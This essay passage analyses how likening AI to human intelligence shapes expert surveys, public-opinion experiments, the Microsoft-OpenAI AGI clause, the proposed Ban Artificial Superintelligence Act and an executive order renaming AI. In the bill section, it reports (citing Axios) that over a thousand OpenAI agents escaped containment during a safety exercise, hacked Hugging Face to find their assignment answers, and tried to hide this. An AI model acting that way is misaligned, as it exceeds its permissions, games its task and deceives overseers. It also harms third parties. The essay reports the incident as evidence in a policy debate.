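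Different people answered in 2016 and 2019, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that researchers were mostly answering a general question about when AI will be "as good as us", and paid little attention to the exact definition. This is a reason to be much more cautious about quoting a survey date for human-level AI as if it were a measurement.

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts varied the wording of a question about the danger of AI. It asked some researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others for the probability that "human inability to control" advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10 per cent.

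Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the second answer ought to be lower. Different researchers answered each question, so no one had to contradict themselves. People also like round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10. Even so, naming a way the disaster could happen probably made it easier to imagine and so seem more likely. Psychologists have found the same mistake in many other settings.

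That result is about losing control, though, and both questions left out any comparison with human intelligence.

### Experiments on the public

Markus Langer and colleagues tested the effect of names more directly in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022). In two studies, with 397 and 622 people, they described decision-making software but varied what they called it. The name changed how complex people thought the software was and how much they trusted it. So a label alone can change opinions, at least about fairly ordinary software, though Langer and colleagues did not ask about catastrophe.

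Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it was already doing, or described its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about such risks but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, which worried participants much more throughout.

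Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is doing now, and their result is good evidence against it, at least for individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, points out that the result doesn't show whether such talk distracts institutions. A government whose only AI committee meets ten times a year can't discuss every risk, even if every member is worried about all of them.

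The experiment is weaker evidence about wording, because a headline saying that scientists fear extinction contains different information from one about biased hiring software. Readers who became more worried may reasonably have taken the scientists' opinion as evidence. It's also unclear how long the worry lasted. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the change produced by a conversation with an AI faded within months, and the effect of a headline, which takes seconds to read, may fade at least as quickly.

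None of these experiments ran the test needed to find out whether the comparison itself frightens people. Researchers would need to describe one system in several ways. One group might read that an AI "matches human intelligence", while another reads a list of the jobs it can do and its error rate at each. Both groups would then estimate how dangerous it is, and do so again a few months later. The 2026 review also concludes that the specific causal role of human-like descriptions "requires further empirical investigation".

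There is decent evidence that wording can change stated beliefs about AI, including beliefs about its danger. It is plausible but unproven that comparing AI with human beings makes people fear AI.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Companies and lawmakers put their wording in writing, so we can see where institutions use it without running an experiment. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows one term through seven years of announcements. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end.

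OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a definition of AGI that was easy to meet, and Microsoft from one that was hard to meet. The Charter's standard of "most economically valuable work" is much too vague for a contract worth billions, because lawyers could argue for years about which work counts as economically valuable and what "most" means.

In 2023 the companies agreed on a definition of AGI that was easier to check, according to documents that the news site The Information reported on in December 2024. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

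An accountant could apply that test, but it has little to do with intelligence. Suppose 500 million people paid $20 a month for an AI that tidied up their emails, and OpenAI kept a fifth of the money as profit. OpenAI would make $24 billion a year, which would show that the product could generate $100 billion in profit in a little over four years. An AI that could do any job in the world but cost more to run than a human worker might never make a profit, in which case it would not count as AGI.

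In October 2025 the companies changed the process, and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. This took the final decision away from OpenAI, which had the most to gain from declaring early. The change did not settle what criteria the experts would use, and a panel that included both Marcus and Chen would have had trouble agreeing on whether any model of the past two years was AGI.

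The new agreement also made it matter less whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032, even for models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft would still lose its exclusive rights as soon as the panel verified AGI.

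On 27 April 2026 the companies removed most of what was left. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead.

Five months later, Brockman said he personally thought AGI had arrived. If OpenAI had formally declared this under the October 2025 terms, the panel would have had to meet, and Microsoft could have lost its exclusivity. By September 2026, he could say it without any obvious effect on the contract.

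The clause is the clearest case of the comparison affecting an institution. Two of the world's largest technology companies tied valuable rights to the idea of AI that outperforms people, found the idea hard to apply, and renegotiated until very little depended on it. Public fear of AI played no obvious part in these decisions.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in early September 2026 and published it later that month, but it has not become law. The sponsors use "superintelligence" much more broadly than usual. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the word usually means theoretical AI that surpasses even AGI.

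Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives two ways for a system to qualify as superintelligence. The first is for its abilities to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or for the system to be easily modifiable so that they would. The second is for it to be able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the American government.

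Under the first part of the definition, a machine need only match people. A machine equal to an ordinary office worker falls far short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but could easily meet this one, so the bill would in effect ban AGI under the name of superintelligence. But Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that the ban covers systems that "surpass human intelligence". Under that description, a machine that only equalled us would be legal.

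The summary also leaves open which people the machine has to match, so a court would have to choose. If the standard is an average adult, a prosecutor could cite Chen and colleagues, who argued that language models had general intelligence by February 2026. If it's an experienced employee, the defence could cite Hong, who found that the best models of November were not good enough to do the work at Epoch AI. Under the bill, individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

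The second part avoids this problem because it describes a danger and doesn't mention human abilities. It would cover a system that was brilliant at hacking and manipulation but couldn't do long division. But nobody can safely test whether an AI could overthrow the government, so regulators would have to infer this from smaller abilities.

The bill therefore also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and any one of them makes a system illegal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also mentions the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive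 humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. This is hard to dispute, because the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill would ban developing, funding, deploying or possessing such a system, so a university might break the law by keeping a copy of a model on a hard drive. Reason also notes that people could face criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate violations.

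Some of the traits are very broad. Deceiving humans, for example, includes bluffing, which has helped poker programs beat professionals since 2017. A prosecutor would presumably not call a poker program a precursor of superintelligence, but people who face 20 years in prison would want more certainty.

The objection shows that the bill is much broader than its title suggests, but not that it is a mistake, because a law against a dangerous product normally covers the versions already on sale. The sponsors could cite an attack that Sanders mentioned when announcing the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. A ban limited to AI that outperforms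 people at everything would not have covered those agents.

The precursor traits are like the capability thresholds that AI companies set for themselves, except that a company that crosses its own threshold usually has to add safeguards, whereas a company that crossed one of these would have to stop. A threshold that leads to extra monitoring can reasonably be set low, because a false alarm does little harm, but the same low threshold is far harder to defend when crossing it can lead to a prison sentence.

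A bill's wording can matter a lot to its supporters. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026) wrote that he was happy with Sanders's post on X, which asked for a global pause on advanced AI because companies can't control it. He also wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. But he opposed the bill because he thought a permanent ban by one country went too far.

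In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. That bill would drop the comparison with human intelligence, but it would also need to define recursive self-improvement. Reason found that the existing bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it.

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

While Sanders and Casar were trying to ban superintelligence, President Trump was using that name for all AI. According to Roll Call, he said the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". On 29 September 2026 he signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in new official documents.

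The order uses an existing legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This includes spam filters and programs that suggest what to watch next, though neither is very intelligent.

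The definitions now in circulation give very different answers about the same machines:

| System | Bostrom's superintelligence | Reported $100 billion test for AGI | Bill: superintelligence | Bill: precursor traits | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Narrow tool for designing pathogens | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI equal to an average adult at all mental work | No | Depends on its running costs | Yes, if average adults are the standard | Yes, since most adults can deceive people | Yes |
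| Best public models of late 2026 | No | Possibly | Arguable | Yes, by the sponsors' account | Yes |

So far the order has changed the wording agencies use much more than what they regulate. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording and still cover the same technologies. Wiley warns of problems if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance rules. For example, a supplier might have to work out whether a federal contract that mentions SI covers the same software as a state law that mentions AI.

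The legal definition may also change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft one. If Congress adopted a narrower or broader definition, the change of name would lead to a change in what the law covers.

In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still wrote "AI" instead of the new name, although Trump had called people who don't use it "the enemy". He defended the name again that week, saying "It's not artificial, it's super", and then added that it might sometimes be "too super".

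Nobody appears to have measured whether the new name makes people more or less afraid of AI. "Super" may make a dull program sound powerful, but people who hear the word every time they deal with the tax office may stop finding it alarming. Comparing opinion before and after the order wouldn't isolate the name's effect, because OpenAI released Astra and announced hundreds of mathematical results within weeks of the order.

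The order makes future surveys harder to interpret. A pollster who asked Americans in 2025 whether the government should ban superintelligence was asking about a hypothetical machine far more capable than any person. If a pollster repeats the question in 2027, some respondents may think it refers to software they already use, such as a spam filter.
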